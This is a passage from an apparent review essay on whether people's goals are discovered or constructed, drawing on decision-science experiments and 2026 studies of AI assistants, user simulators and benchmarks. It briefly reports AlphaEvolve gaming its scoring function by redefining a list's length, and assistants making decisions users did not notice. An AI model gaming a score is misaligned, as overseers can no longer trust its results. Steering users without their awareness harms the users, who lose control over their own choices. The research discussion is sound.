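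Market experience did reduce a different anomaly in the same experiment. At first, people asked much more to give up a bet than they would pay to get it, but this gap shrank over the six rounds. So repetition can reduce some inconsistencies and leave others. The experiment also has a limit that favours Plott, which is that nobody played out the bets between rounds. Participants learned what other people would pay but not what it was like to own a long shot and lose.

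Robert Sugden, one of the three experimenters, recounts the wider dispute in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024). He and his colleagues often found that violations of standard theory survived repeated experience with real incentives. Kahneman objected to Plott's method. He thought Plott assumed that people were rational underneath whenever their behaviour was not, and used psychology only to explain the mistakes. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that explains illusions but assumes accurate sight needs no explanation. The same objection applies to anyone who assumes a hidden goal by default and asks for evidence only when a user seems not to have one.

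Even if Plott is right about markets, his hypothesis supports the fixed-goal model only where people get the practice he describes. Someone who orders groceries every week may get it, but the woman with the resignation letter will perhaps write three or four in her life, and she will never see what would have happened if she had sent a different version.

### Dormant preferences and basic values

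People can also discover a preference without practice. In his 2008 article *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?*, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued that researchers had come to underrate *inherent preferences*, lasting dispositions that may lie dormant until a person encounters the right object. A shopper who sees soft, medium and firm pillows may pick the medium one only because it is in the middle, but the shop's display does not affect whether the shopper sleeps well on it.

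The journal published several replies, including one from Bettman, Luce and Payne, whose own theory of constructed choice already allowed for stable preferences about familiar things, so the two sides disagreed less than it might seem from their labels. Testing for a dormant preference is harder than reconciling them, because any lasting like or dislike can easily be attributed to one afterward. Sleepers probably learn something about their necks from one night on the pillow, but over a month they may also get used to it. One could separate the two effects by having people try the pillows in different orders and checking whether the order affects which one they end up liking.

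Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article *Value Elicitation* describes a range of views about how fully people have worked out their values before a question comes up. At one end, people have an articulated value for every question they might be asked, and a researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other end, people have worked out answers only to the most familiar questions and have to build the rest from a few basic values. In between, people have stable views on parts of a problem but haven't put them together.

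The woman with the resignation letter may be close to the basic-values end of this range. Suppose she values her health, her income and her friends at work. Those values may rule out keeping her job as it is, but they don't determine whether she should choose a four-day week or a transfer. If she settles on the four-day week, she has built that answer from values she already had, and her choice depends partly on which of them came to mind. Calling the whole want either discovered or constructed would be misleading.

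### Objectives that people recognise but did not list

The experiments on bets and prices concern choices between options. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked instead whether people can list what they want from an important decision. In their first study, MBA students wrote down every objective that mattered in choosing an MBA programme. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28. Finally, they matched the ticked objectives to their own lists, so that an objective they had worded differently would not count as an omission.

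The 62 people who completed the task properly ticked 13.6 objectives on average. They had come up with 6.0 of these themselves and missed the other 7.6. The missed objectives included four of the ten they ranked most important, and 10% of the participants had missed the one they ranked first. All 62 had already been through this decision in real life.

People might have ranked their own objectives higher out of pride, or ranked the ones they had missed higher because the omissions had just surprised them. In a second study, Bond and colleagues therefore waited a week before asking for the rankings, when people were less likely to remember which objectives were their own. This time, 35% of the 70 participants had missed their most important objective.

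A third study followed 28 students who were choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through, but on average still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 and the ones they had thought of themselves 7.4.

This looks like discovery, because the students knew the subject, had good reason to think about it, and rated the missed objectives almost as highly as their own. They also did not approve of everything they saw, giving only 2.9 to mentoring other employees, an objective that Bond and colleagues had added and nobody had mentioned. The rating for improving communication skills fits discovery less well. Only five participants had ticked that objective, but it scored 4.7 when everyone had to rate it. People evidently give some weight to a sensible-sounding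 objective that they passed over a few days earlier. The missed objectives scored about two points higher, so this tendency probably explains only part of their rating.

Recognition still doesn't prove that an objective existed before. A student who ticks "offers the chance to learn new skills" might remember wanting this, or might decide on the spot that an internship ought to provide it. In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), the same researchers acknowledge that people may recall objectives they already have or construct them from more general knowledge.

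One result from the follow-up favours discovery somewhat more. When the researchers told people that their lists lacked important objectives and challenged them to add more, they added others of similar quality. The challenge didn't name any objectives, so people could not have copied the additions from a list, but they could have worked them out from what students tend to want.

The researchers also asked students why they had missed objectives for choosing a poster. About half of those who gave a usable answer said their thinking had been too narrow, and about a third said it had been too shallow. These explanations are weak evidence, because people in the choice-blindness experiments readily explained choices they had never made.

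Even if all of the missed objectives existed beforehand, the fixed-goal model also requires a ranking that combines them. A student may have wanted good pay and an interesting city all along without knowing how much pay to give up for the city. These studies support the existence of many separate aims but leave open whether people have such a ranking.

### Targets that take shape during the work

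Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boundaries of Automation* that goals themselves can be constructed. They define a *target* as the structure of evaluation that at least partly determines what counts as success, relevance, improvement or failure at a given moment. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a picture of a modern coffee shop. Asking for a brighter picture changes the picture but not the target. After seeing several versions, the user realises that a warm, quiet neighbourhood café would be better, and from then on a good picture of a modern coffee shop no longer counts as success.

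The term *target emergence* covers three ways a user's target can become clear or take shape during an interaction. The interaction *reveals* a target if the user already had it but couldn't express it. It *refines* a target if a broad aim gains definite criteria, as when a researcher who wants a persuasive paper works out that it must be clear, rigorous and accessible. It *constitutes* a target if the standard itself forms or changes, as when a designer starts out wanting a minimalist look and ends up caring most about accessibility. A revealed target is compatible with the fixed-goal model, but the claim that in some tasks the target becomes determinate only through interaction challenges it.

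Fourati and colleagues express this as an equation:

G_{t+1} = Φ_G(H_t)

G_{t+1} is the target after the next round. H_t is the history so far, including earlier targets, drafts and reactions, and Φ_G is the process that turns this history into the next target. In the fixed-goal model, the target is G_0 in every round. The equation describes the alternative but gives no evidence for it. Fourati and colleagues put no restrictions on Φ_G, so a process that always returned the original target would also satisfy the equation.

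They also consider an AI system that correctly predicts the switch to a neighbourhood café and produces that picture at once. They argue that the user might reject it because the comparisons that would have made it appealing haven't taken place. If the system adds a persuasive explanation and the user accepts the picture, the explanation has formed the target, as the comparisons would have, but faster.

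A defender of the fixed-goal model could say that the user always liked cosy places better but, like Bond's students, didn't think of this until something prompted it. Fourati and colleagues accept that hidden preferences explain some revealed targets, but think this explanation is less convincing when the standard itself changes. Watching one user change direction won't show which account is right, because both predict that a user may reject the café at first and want it later.

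### Giving similar users different histories

Fourati and colleagues suggest that the two accounts predict different outcomes. If conversation only uncovers a goal, users who start out alike should end up with similar goals whatever route they take, but if conversation helps to form the goal, the route should affect which goal they end up with. *Path dependence* means that different reasonable conversation histories would leave the same user with different goals. One user can't go through two histories from the same starting point, so a test has to compare groups.

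Researchers could recruit people with similar requests and assign each at random to one of two histories, both of which a competent assistant might have produced. Random assignment makes the mix of earlier goals roughly the same in both groups. If the conversations fully uncover those goals and do nothing else, the mix of final goals should be roughly the same as well. For every goal g:

P(final goal is g | history A) = P(final goal is g | history B)

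Suppose 100 exhausted employees hear about shorter hours first and another 100 hear about transfers first. At the end, 60 people in one group and 25 in the other want a four-day week. Ignoring chance differences between the groups, at least 35% of such people would have answered differently if they had heard about the other option first. The true share could be higher, because the order may have moved some people in the opposite direction, cancelling out others in the totals. For the same reason, equal totals would not prove that the order affected no one.

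The result should depend heavily on the task. If a programmer's function drops the last item in a list, one assistant might ask for the error message and another might start by writing a test, but the programmer should want all the items back by the end of either conversation. The programmer could still want the rest of the code tidied up after one conversation and not after the other.

A shopper's wants for a sweater are likely to be a mixture of discovered and constructed ones. A shopper whose skin reacts to wool will probably reject it after trying it on, whether it comes up first or last. The preferred colour and price may well depend on what the shopper saw first, as in the anchoring experiments.

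Similar students seem likely to end up wanting different tones for an essay if they see different first drafts, and both may be happy with the result. A student who sees a wry draft first may develop a taste for it and cut everything solemn, while a similar student who sees an earnest draft first may come to prefer that and cut anything wry.

A career choice is harder to test. A nurse who wants to leave the ward might become interested in pharmaceutical sales if the conversation starts with salaries, or in teaching if it starts with good days at work. A week of shadowing someone in each job might remove some of that difference. But a career also changes the people who follow it, so two nurses who were alike at the start could take different jobs and, ten years later, each be content and glad not to have the other's.

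Kahneman described to Sugden an informal observation that works like a small version of this test. People imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they have lost either their ticket or the same amount in cash, and they decide in each case whether to buy a ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often switched from not buying to buying when they considered the lost cash. People who considered the lost cash first decided to buy and stayed with that answer. Both orders therefore tended to end in a decision to buy. A simple wish to be consistent doesn't explain this, since it would have kept each group at its first answer.

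Kahneman saw no such agreement on a problem about saving lives, where people's choices depend on whether the options describe lives saved or lives lost. When people saw that their two answers conflicted, they were "dumbfounded" and couldn't say which was really theirs. These were casual observations without published numbers, but they suggest that people given the same test can converge on one question and not on another.

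Groups can also differ even when everyone has a fixed goal, most obviously because they have different information. If only one group learns that the company allows four-day weeks, people with identical goals will make different requests. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving both groups the same facts in a different order. A conversation may also end after uncovering only part of what each person wanted. To check for both problems, researchers could show each group what the other saw and let people revise their answers. If the groups then agree, the original difference came from missing information or unfinished discovery. If they still disagree, people may have formed different goals, or they may just be reluctant to abandon something they have spent an hour on. Fourati and colleagues add that unstable preferences and ordinary changes of mind can look like target emergence, so researchers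 also need to know how much people vary when they have the same history.

Convergence can also mislead. Fourati and colleagues warn of *target collapse*, in which an AI system steers different users towards the same few options before they have explored others. If an assistant recommends a four-day week in every conversation, whatever the opening question, the groups may agree because of that recommendation. Cox and Grether's auctions had a similar problem, since a market price can pull everyone's valuations towards it. A fair test therefore needs histories that differ in which options they make attractive, as well as in wording.

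### Answers with nothing behind them

Sometimes people answer a question without having found or formed any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise this possibility about the ratings that developers use to train language models. They borrow the term *non-attitude* from research on opinion surveys. In 1964, Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers at different times were only weakly related, which suggested that many of them had no opinion to report.

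Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a person's answers stay the same when the question's meaning does. Researchers can repeat the question later, reword it, change the order of the options, or compare answers to several questions about the same value. Instability over time suggests a non-attitude, while sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also separate out mistakes caused by the task, such as a rater misreading a response. The remaining answers reflect genuine preferences, though some may be weak.

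They tried this on two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored AI responses out of 100, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). They then examined 44 of these inconsistencies in which the item was exactly the same. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one time and evasive at another.

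Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. The split also depends partly on how Ghafouri and colleagues define the categories. They call an unstable rating a non-attitude when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, and a constructed preference when it gives several. Given that definition, we would expect inconsistent ratings of generic content to be classed as non-attitudes, and all of them were.

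In PluriHarms, the other dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. In 281 comparisons between differently worded requests with the same meaning, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a differently worded one 0. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. But most ratings changed little when the wording changed, which is hard to explain if people had nothing in mind when they gave them.

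These checks can miss a disagreement about what the question means, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will be as consistent as someone who always takes it to mean comforting. They also can't establish when a preference began, because people may keep a preference after constructing it. If the woman with the resignation letter still wants a four-day week a month later, however the question is worded, she has a real preference by then. To find out whether she had it before the assistant mentioned shorter hours, we would need evidence from before the conversation, such as a message to a friend about wanting her Fridays back.

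## Goals that form in conversation with an AI assistant

In 2026, several research groups built simulated users that begin a conversation without fully knowing what they want. CollabLLM's simulated user has the whole article from the first turn but describes it vaguely, so a well-chosen question can always get a useful answer. The newer simulated users can't answer some questions until the assistant has shown or explained something to them, so an assistant that only asks questions will make little progress.

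### From an animal to a cat

Kim and colleagues developed DiscoverLLM, a method for training assistants to work with users who form their goals during a conversation. In their opening example, a user wants a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, but the user can't say why and has no answer when the assistant asks what tone to use. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realises that the essay should be restrained but revealing.

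In the formal version, the user's *intent state*, I_t, contains the requirements that the user is aware of at turn t. Ref(I_t) contains the possible refinements, which are more specific requirements that the user hasn't thought of but would adopt if they came up. After each reply, r, the intent state updates:

I_{t+1} = I_t ∪ {x ∈ Ref(I_t) : φ(r, x) = 1}

The function φ(r, x) equals 1 if the reply r contains a direct question about refinement x or something that satisfies it, and 0 otherwise. The user keeps every earlier requirement and adds each refinement for which φ equals 1. Users can ask only for things already in I_t.

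Suppose someone wants a poem with an animal in it. The simulator stores the refinements as a tree, in which "animal" leads to "pet", and "pet" leads to both "cat" and "indoors". A conversation might go like this:

| Assistant's reply | Refinements it brings up | What the user now knows they want |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | An animal |
| A poem about a dog | Pet | An animal, a pet |
| "What type of pet?" | None | An animal, a pet |
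| Three possible openings, one about a cat on a kitchen chair | Cat, indoors | An animal, a pet, a cat, an indoor setting |

"What type of pet?" fails because the user would have to supply the word "cat", which isn't in I_t yet. The user can at most suggest trying another type of pet. "Would you like a cat?" should work, because it names the refinement. So the model is an argument only against questions that leave the user to think of the options.

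The order of replies also matters. If the first poem had been about a cat, the user would have learned only that they wanted a pet, because "cat" doesn't enter Ref(I_t) until "pet" is in I_t. Poems about related animals, such as rabbits and hamsters, can also eventually lead the user to cats. Each near miss adds to a running score, and once the score passes a random threshold, the user moves a step closer to recognising the refinement.

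The training reward for a reply is the number of requirements it adds, minus a penalty for length:

reward(r) = |I_{t+1}| − |I_t| − length penalty

The penalty is at most 1. Before any penalty, the poem about the dog scores 1, the open question scores 0 and the three openings score 2.

Kim and colleagues used this reward to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on creative writing, technical writing and drawing. They measured the share of refinements the simulated user had discovered after five turns, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered. In creative writing, the untrained Qwen model scored 35.2%. Instructions to help users discover what they wanted raised its score to 39.0%, and the best training method raised it to 45.2%. Llama's score in technical writing was almost unchanged by training (49.0%, compared with 49.1% without it).

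CollabLLM scored slightly below its untrained base model on all three tasks, mainly because it asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. This result partly follows from the simulator's rules, which make open questions fail. But the DiscoverLLM models also did at least as well as the alternatives on CollabLLM's simulator, so learning to offer options did not make them worse at finding out what a better-informed user wants.

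In a study with 75 people, each participant wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the model with instructions. These percentages are consistent with groups of 25, in which case 84% and 80% differ by one person. Some participants said DiscoverLLM "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options overwhelming or a bit standardised. The study suggests that people didn't mind the new behaviour, but it is too small to show that they preferred DiscoverLLM to the untrained model.

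Kim and colleagues also read all 75 conversations to check their assumption that users keep the requirements they discover. They found a genuine reversal in only four. This supports the assumption for short writing tasks, but it doesn't show that the requirements existed beforehand, because someone can keep forming new wants without reversing earlier ones. Participants spent only about 15 minutes on a topic from a set list, so they had little time or reason to reconsider.

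### Questions, examples and explanations

DiscoverLLM treats all refinements alike, but some are harder to form a view on than others. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a first-time buyer of hiking boots. The buyer can state a size and a budget but may never have heard of lug depth, a property of the sole that affects which terrain the boots are safe on. Asking such a buyer how deep the lugs should be won't help.

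Their model of the user, CoPref, has a *preference state*, S_t, which is the set of features that the user has a preference about at turn t. CoPref borrows three categories from the economics of information and links each to what an assistant must do before the user can form a preference:

- *Search features*, such as price, need only a question.
- *Experience features*, such as whether a film builds tension slowly, need examples that the user can react to.
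- *Credence features*, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, need an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues tested these categories on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a question about one feature and could answer it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. Every feature except gender fell into different categories for different people.

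The study shows that people often don't have an answer ready but often give one after some help. Those answers may not be stable preferences. Saracay and colleagues counted a feature as "unlocked" if the participant then wrote anything that stated a preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues found with ratings that people can give answers they would not repeat later. The study also had no group that saw the question a second time without help, and some people in such a group might have answered too. Finally, the study can't distinguish discovering a preference from constructing one, because different examples might have led the same person to choose a different neckline.

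CoShop is a benchmark that puts CoPref users into online shops for clothes, films and books. Each shop has 100 simulated users, each based on a real customer, and the user's target is an item that the customer bought or rated highly. On average, a simulated clothes shopper starts with preferences about roughly 4 of the 37 or so features that apply to the target. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the user picks the target, so it has to find the right item and leave the user with enough preferences to recognise it.

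Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time with CoPref users. None of the other models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b) succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the shops.

Unformed preferences explain only part of this fall, because learning preferences through conversation is harder than receiving them in a list, even when the user knows all the answers. Saracay and colleagues measured this difficulty with users who had only search features. GPT-5.2 succeeded with 57.0% of those users and 27.7% of the CoPref users, so its success rate roughly halved when asking questions was no longer enough.

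The assistants mostly asked questions and showed examples. None regularly offered explanations, although their instructions summarized the three categories, so they unlocked no credence features. They also described their examples in too little detail, often repeating features the user already knew about. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with complete ones, the share of preferences its users formed rose from 44% to 61%, and its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

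The benchmark may overstate how much explanation people need. It uses each user's past purchases to classify features, and treats a feature as a credence feature, one that needs explanation, if the target item's value for it is rare in the catalogue or one the user has tended to avoid. This makes the author's name a credence feature for every simulated reader. Real readers can usually say which authors they like, so some of the low scores for books (20% at best) may reflect this classification.

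### Preferences that appear or give way

A user may also have to give up something they wanted, which can't happen in CoPref because preferences never change once they form. *ACCORD* (2026) is a benchmark in which shoppers and travellers have four kinds of preference:

- In *hard underspecification*, the user has a firm requirement but hasn't mentioned it, such as a shoe size.
- In *soft underspecification*, the user has an unmentioned wish and would accept an outcome without it.
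- An *unachievable preference* is one that no available option can meet, such as a colour that is out of stock. The user will accept a fallback if the assistant explains the problem.
- A *triggered preference* forms only when the assistant mentions something relevant. For example, someone looking at running shoes may want a carbon-fibre plate after learning that some shoes have one.

The benchmark includes 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. Across the five models, completed tasks received these average scores out of 1 under the standard prompt:

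| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Soft underspecification | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Unachievable | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

The scores for soft preferences are high partly because an assistant gets some credit even for those it doesn't satisfy. *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind for every model in both settings, but its detailed results support this only for shopping. In travel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on unachievable preferences, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly on both, and only Llama-3.1-70B did clearly worse on triggered ones. The shopping result is also based on only about 35 triggered preferences.

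Triggered preferences are hard because the simulated user reveals them only if the assistant mentions the specific feature, and deflects general questions such as "anything else?". Most of the models wrote very little to the user. In completed shopping tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 typically bought something without messaging the user at all. The difference between the travel and shopping settings may come from the number of options, since a traveller chooses from about 14 for each booking while the shop has more than a million products. An assistant that describes a few flights is quite likely to mention the feature that matters.

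When a user's preference can't be met, the assistant has to learn what the user wants, establish that it isn't available, say so, and then find out what fallback the user would accept. The travel tasks include a decoy that meets every requirement except the fallback, so an assistant that skips this negotiation is likely to book the wrong thing. Asking the models to consider their uncertainty before each action did not consistently improve their results.

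OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores on both benchmarks probably understate what the best assistants can now do. Greater general ability alone seems less likely to solve the difficulty with triggered preferences, because a capable assistant may still try to help quickly by searching on its own and sending few messages. GPT-5.2 behaved somewhat like this in CoShop, where it ended 37% of conversations after two turns.

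Some preferences that *ACCORD* classes as triggered look like ones the user already had. In one travel task, the user refuses to fly with any of three named airlines but says so only if the information comes up. Most people who avoid an airline know this before they start looking for flights.

### An answer written in advance

These simulated users learn what they want during the conversation, but everything they can learn was written down beforehand. Kim and colleagues built each tree from a finished story, article or drawing. They had a language model list the requirements the work satisfied, make them gradually vaguer, and arrange them from general to specific. CoShop's target is a product that someone has already chosen. *ACCORD* creates each shopping task by starting with a product and working backwards to a person who might want it. Each of its travel bookings has a single "gold option"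 that meets all the requirements.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that "we model discovery rather than construction". Their assistant can bring out only possibilities that users are already disposed towards. They also accept that real users may have no initial direction, which would give the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. Saracay and colleagues use the word "construct" in their title, but their users also only discover preferences. CoPref assumes that the user has a latent target item and prefers the target's value for every feature. If the target boots have deep lugs, an assistant can explain lugs well or badly, but its explanation can produce only a preference for deep lugs.

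The fixed-goal model's three claims therefore still hold, but the goal is now hidden from the user as well as the assistant. The tree or target exists before the conversation (*existence*), nothing the assistant does can alter it (*independence*), and it defines success (*authority*). In DiscoverLLM, any two conversations that bring up every refinement will end in the same state. Shorter conversations may leave users aware of different parts of the tree, but they can't leave one user wanting a cat and an otherwise identical user wanting a dog.

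For the woman with the resignation letter, a tree might run from "less exhausted" to "shorter hours" to "a four-day week". If the assistant suggested a transfer instead, that could at most help her by ruling out an option. The simulator can represent a woman who was always going to want shorter hours once she heard about them, but not one who would have been drawn to whichever option came up first.

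DiscoverLLM trains the assistant with a simulated user and rewards it each time the user's list of requirements grows. Only things the user would welcome can join the list, so the assistant's suggestions can't do any harm beyond wasting words. With a real person, the same habit of making suggestions could create wants that the person would otherwise never have had, and nothing in the simulated training would discourage it.

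Simulated users can change their minds during a conversation and still have a goal that was fixed in advance. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations in which users reveal details, revise them and switch tasks. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, narrow the search to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table. The last request comes from an existing test problem, and the earlier ones are invented to lead up to it. If the original problem mentions Brooklyn, a language model makes up a different location for the user to mention first. The user then changes the location as planned, whatever the assistant has said.

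This design is useful for testing whether assistants keep up with changes during a conversation. GPT-5.5, which is newer than the models in CoShop and *ACCORD*, solved 99.0% of a set of school-level maths problems when it saw each problem in full, but 80.5% after six changes spread over a conversation. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 82.0% and 83.0% on the same conversations, so the newer model had no advantage. The drop was much smaller in some other areas, such as software problems, where Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 86% to 84%. These results don't show how a user's goal forms, because Tack and colleagues fixed the goal and every step towards it before the assistant joined in.

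Benchmarks based on real programming sessions also rely on fixed answers. The simulated developer in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) reveals requirements gradually, inspects the assistant's work and asks for revisions. This interaction roughly halves the strongest models' success rates, but the original task's automatic checks still determine success. *SWE-Together* (2026) reconstructs tasks from sessions between developers and coding assistants. It works best when users' goals are clearly defined, which the paper lists as a limitation, so it is least suited to sessions in which developers were still deciding what to build.

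### What a benchmark for construction would need

A benchmark for construction would need users whose final goals can differ depending on the conversation. In the poem example, the first appealing draft could rule out some of the alternatives. A user who first sees a good poem about a dog might lose interest in cats and want a poem about a working dog on a hillside. If the same user saw a good poem about a cat first, they might come to want one about a cat at a window. The rule for updating the user's goal would have to depend on the order of the drafts, and different orders would sometimes produce conflicting final requirements.

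Such a simulator is easy to write but hard to justify, since its designer could choose how impressionable the users are. The probabilities would have to come from experiments that give similar people different histories. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses the strengths and weaknesses of this kind of evidence for studying how people change as they use AI. Randomised trials can isolate causes, but participants who know that researchers are logging their conversations may not behave as they would at home. The experiments would also have to record what people wanted before the first message, including any options they had already considered and rejected.

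Scoring is a harder problem, because there would be no reference article or target product to compare the result with. Asking users about their goals doesn't fully solve this. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that reliable records of people's true goals are rare, and that self-reported goals are an imperfect reference when people are still discovering them. The paper proposes that AI systems keep a history of each goal and record whether the user stated it or the system suggested it. A benchmark could use such records to report which goals users tend to form with each assistant, and how often the assistant suggested them, before anyone decides which outcomes count as success.

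### Mathematicians who revise the problem

A study of real users provides some evidence about which parts of a goal change. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly, looking for higher-scoring versions. The mathematician provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a function that scores each new version.

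Bäuerle and colleagues use the term *intentmaking* for the process in which people discover, define and refine their problem by working with the system. Most participants began with a brief description and expected to change it. One deliberately put little thought into the first version, expecting it to be easier to correct the system's guess than to work everything out beforehand. Participants would run a quick test, look at the results, adjust the set-up and start again, often several times before letting an experiment run for days.

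In one case, a mathematician was trying to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of flat planes) as possible. AlphaEvolve was making no progress because the score didn't reflect whether it was getting closer to using one fewer hyperplane. The mathematician asked about partial credit but warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through imperfect solutions while still favouring complete ones.

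The aim in this case stayed the same, and only the way of scoring it changed. Bäuerle and colleagues say that users typically started with a clear mathematical objective but were unsure how to approach and define it. One participant found that AlphaEvolve had cheated by creating a new type of list and changing the meaning of its length, which raised the score without solving anything. The mathematicians could recognise such cheating because they had a standard in mind that their scoring function did not express. Their goal looks more like an unstated or discovered goal than a constructed one.

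AlphaEvolve may have affected what participants wanted to work on more than what they would count as a solution. Participants said that it made starting so easy that they tried ideas as they occurred to them, and many tried ideas that they might not otherwise have had the confidence to spend time on. The study can't establish this effect, because it had no comparison group and nobody knows what the 11 participants would have worked on without AlphaEvolve. Aims are also more likely to stay stable in mathematics, where a proposed solution is usually right or wrong, than in writing a poem, where there is no such check.

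### What conversation logs record

Logs of ordinary conversations cover many more people. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users of a public chatbot. Users settled into habits within a few sessions, and phrasings from their early sessions were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur later. But Zhu and colleagues examined only the first message of each session, and studied how people worded requests rather than what they went on to want, so despite the title, this isn't evidence of path dependence in goals. They also say their data can't support causal claims. People may repeat their early phrasings simply because that is how they write.

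*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to tracking goals. Its system, CoTrace, uses language models to break each conversation into specific requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. CoTrace records who created, revised or deleted each requirement, and whether something the other party did prompted that change. The researchers applied it to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning.

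Users did most of the goal-shaping, and assistants did between 11% and 26% of it, depending on the type of task. Assistants rarely set the overall objective but contributed more to specific requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more new requirements than users did. Similarly, the mathematicians' broad aims were mostly their own, while the details developed as they worked with the system.

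Many of the users' own requirements also followed from something the assistant had done. Kim, Mindel and colleagues sorted a small sample of these and found that 60% arose when a draft or other piece of the assistant's work led the user to notice something missing or ask for a change. This fits DiscoverLLM's assumption that people learn what they want by reacting to drafts. It fits equally well with the idea that people construct their goals during the conversation, because a different draft might have prompted a different request.

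CoTrace can't settle which account is right. *Influence*, in the strict sense, is a change in what the user wants that would not have happened without the assistant's action. Measuring it requires knowing what the user would have wanted otherwise, and a log contains only the conversation that took place. CoTrace instead uses a language model to judge whether one message led to a later requirement. People who checked a sample of its output agreed with it more than 90% of the time, but they were reading the same logs, so they couldn't know what the user would have wanted otherwise either.

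In a separate experiment with simulated users, Kim, Mindel and colleagues varied how specific the users were. When users could choose to be vague, the assistant's share of new requirements rose from 31% to 70%. Sessions with more requirements did not produce better work. If real users behave similarly, assistants will contribute most to the goals of people who start with the vaguest ideas.

*SWE-chat* (2026) offers richer material for this research. It contains real sessions with coding assistants, including the code changes and the points where users redirected or overruled the assistant. Researchers could use it to study how often developers return to their original plan after seeing a working version of something else, although it too would not show what would have happened in a different conversation.

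Users may not notice how much an assistant has decided. Kim, Mindel and colleagues had ten people plan a trip with an AI system and then look at CoTrace's analysis of the conversation. Nine said the analysis showed them something they hadn't been aware of. One was surprised by how many decisions the assistant had made without being told to, and another agreed with the final plan but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". In simulated sessions, assistants fully carried out 35% of the requirements they introduced in the same turn they introduced them, so users would often have seen the result before they could consider the choice.

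## Whether a richer hidden goal can rescue the model

A defender of the fixed-goal model can accept all the evidence on constructed preferences and reply that researchers have picked too simple a hidden variable. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assistance game, θ is a single reward that the human knows from the start, but it could instead be a reward that the user has yet to learn, a sequence of goals, a ranking with gaps, or a full description of how the user responds to conversations. In each case the assistant would still have something hidden to estimate and then serve.

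### A reward the user has to learn

Someone rearranging a desk may find out which layout suits them only by trying a few. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) turn this situation into a game in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In the standard *multi-armed bandit* problem, a player repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, without knowing their average payoffs. In the assistive version, the human asks for an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or another. The human then sees which arm was pulled and receives the reward. The robot never sees the rewards, so it must infer them from what the human asks for next.

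A random draw fixes the payoffs before the first round, and after that only the human's estimate of them changes. All three claims therefore still hold: the reward exists beforehand (*existence*), the robot can't alter it (*independence*), and the total reward defines success (*authority*). The model drops only the assumption that users already know their own goals.

Giving that up changes what a good assistant does. Suppose the user's old layout is comfortable on half of all days, and a new one would be comfortable on four days out of five. The user tries the new layout once, on a day when it is uncomfortable, and goes back. If they always ask for the layout with the best average so far, they will never ask for the new one again, because its average is zero. A robot built to assume that users know what they want will copy their most frequent request and leave them with the worse layout permanently.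 Chan and colleagues prove that this pairing of user and robot can get stuck this way.

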